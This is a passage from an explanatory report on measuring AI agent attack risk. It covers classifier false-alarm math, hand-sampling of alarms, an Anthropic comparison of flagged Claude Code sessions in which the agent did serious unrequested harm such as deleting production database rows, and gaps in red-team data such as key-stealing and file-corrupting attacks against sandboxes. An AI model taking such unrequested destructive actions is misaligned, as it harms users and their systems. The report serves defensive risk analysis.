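Because real attacks are rare compared with false alarms, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the formula's estimate very inaccurate. In the earlier example of a million documents, 100 of them malicious, the classifier flags 10,098, from which the formula correctly gives 100 attacks. But if the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.95% instead of the true 1%, the formula gives about 610. If it assumes 1.05%, the result is negative.

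Checking a sample of the alarms by hand works better. If reviewers examine a random sample of 1,000 flagged documents and find ten real attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the number of attacks among all the flagged documents is about 50 to 185. This estimate excludes attacks that the classifier missed, and new kinds of attack are the most likely to be missed.

Anthropic has published one comparison based on real sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and counted those in which Claude Code did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 6.3% when users approved actions by hand and 2.4% in auto mode.

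These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. However, the comparison does include a measure of severity, which most red-team data lack.

### The empty terms in the risk formula

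Red-team data leave gaps in all four factors of expected loss:

| Factor | What red-team data provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attack campaigns | Nothing | Counts of attempts in real use |
| Chance that the agent attempts the harmful act | A rate for the attacks in the test | The mix of attacks that real attackers use |
| Chance that the attempt takes effect | A rate, if the test includes the company's own controls and checks the outcome | Results for most real deployments |
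| Loss when it does | At most a severity score | The cost to a particular company |

The third factor is often missing from competitions. Many of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios used a language model or a prepared response in place of the real tool. A harmful tool call counted towards success even if a company's sandbox or credential proxy would have stopped it.

A company can estimate the relative reduction in risk from a defence without knowing how many attack campaigns it faces or what each one costs, as long as the defence changes neither. To estimate the absolute reduction, it needs both figures.

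Even the relative figure depends on the mix of attacks. The 2025 competition awarded some prizes for the number of successful attacks, which encourages participants to choose the easiest attacks, while thieves choose the most profitable ones. Suppose a sandbox stops 90% of attacks that steal keys and 10% of attacks that corrupt project files, and that each successful attack of either kind causes the same loss. In a test with equal numbers of each, the sandbox removes 50% of the risk. If nine out of ten real attacks corrupt files, it removes only 18%, and if nine out of ten steal keys, it removes 82%.
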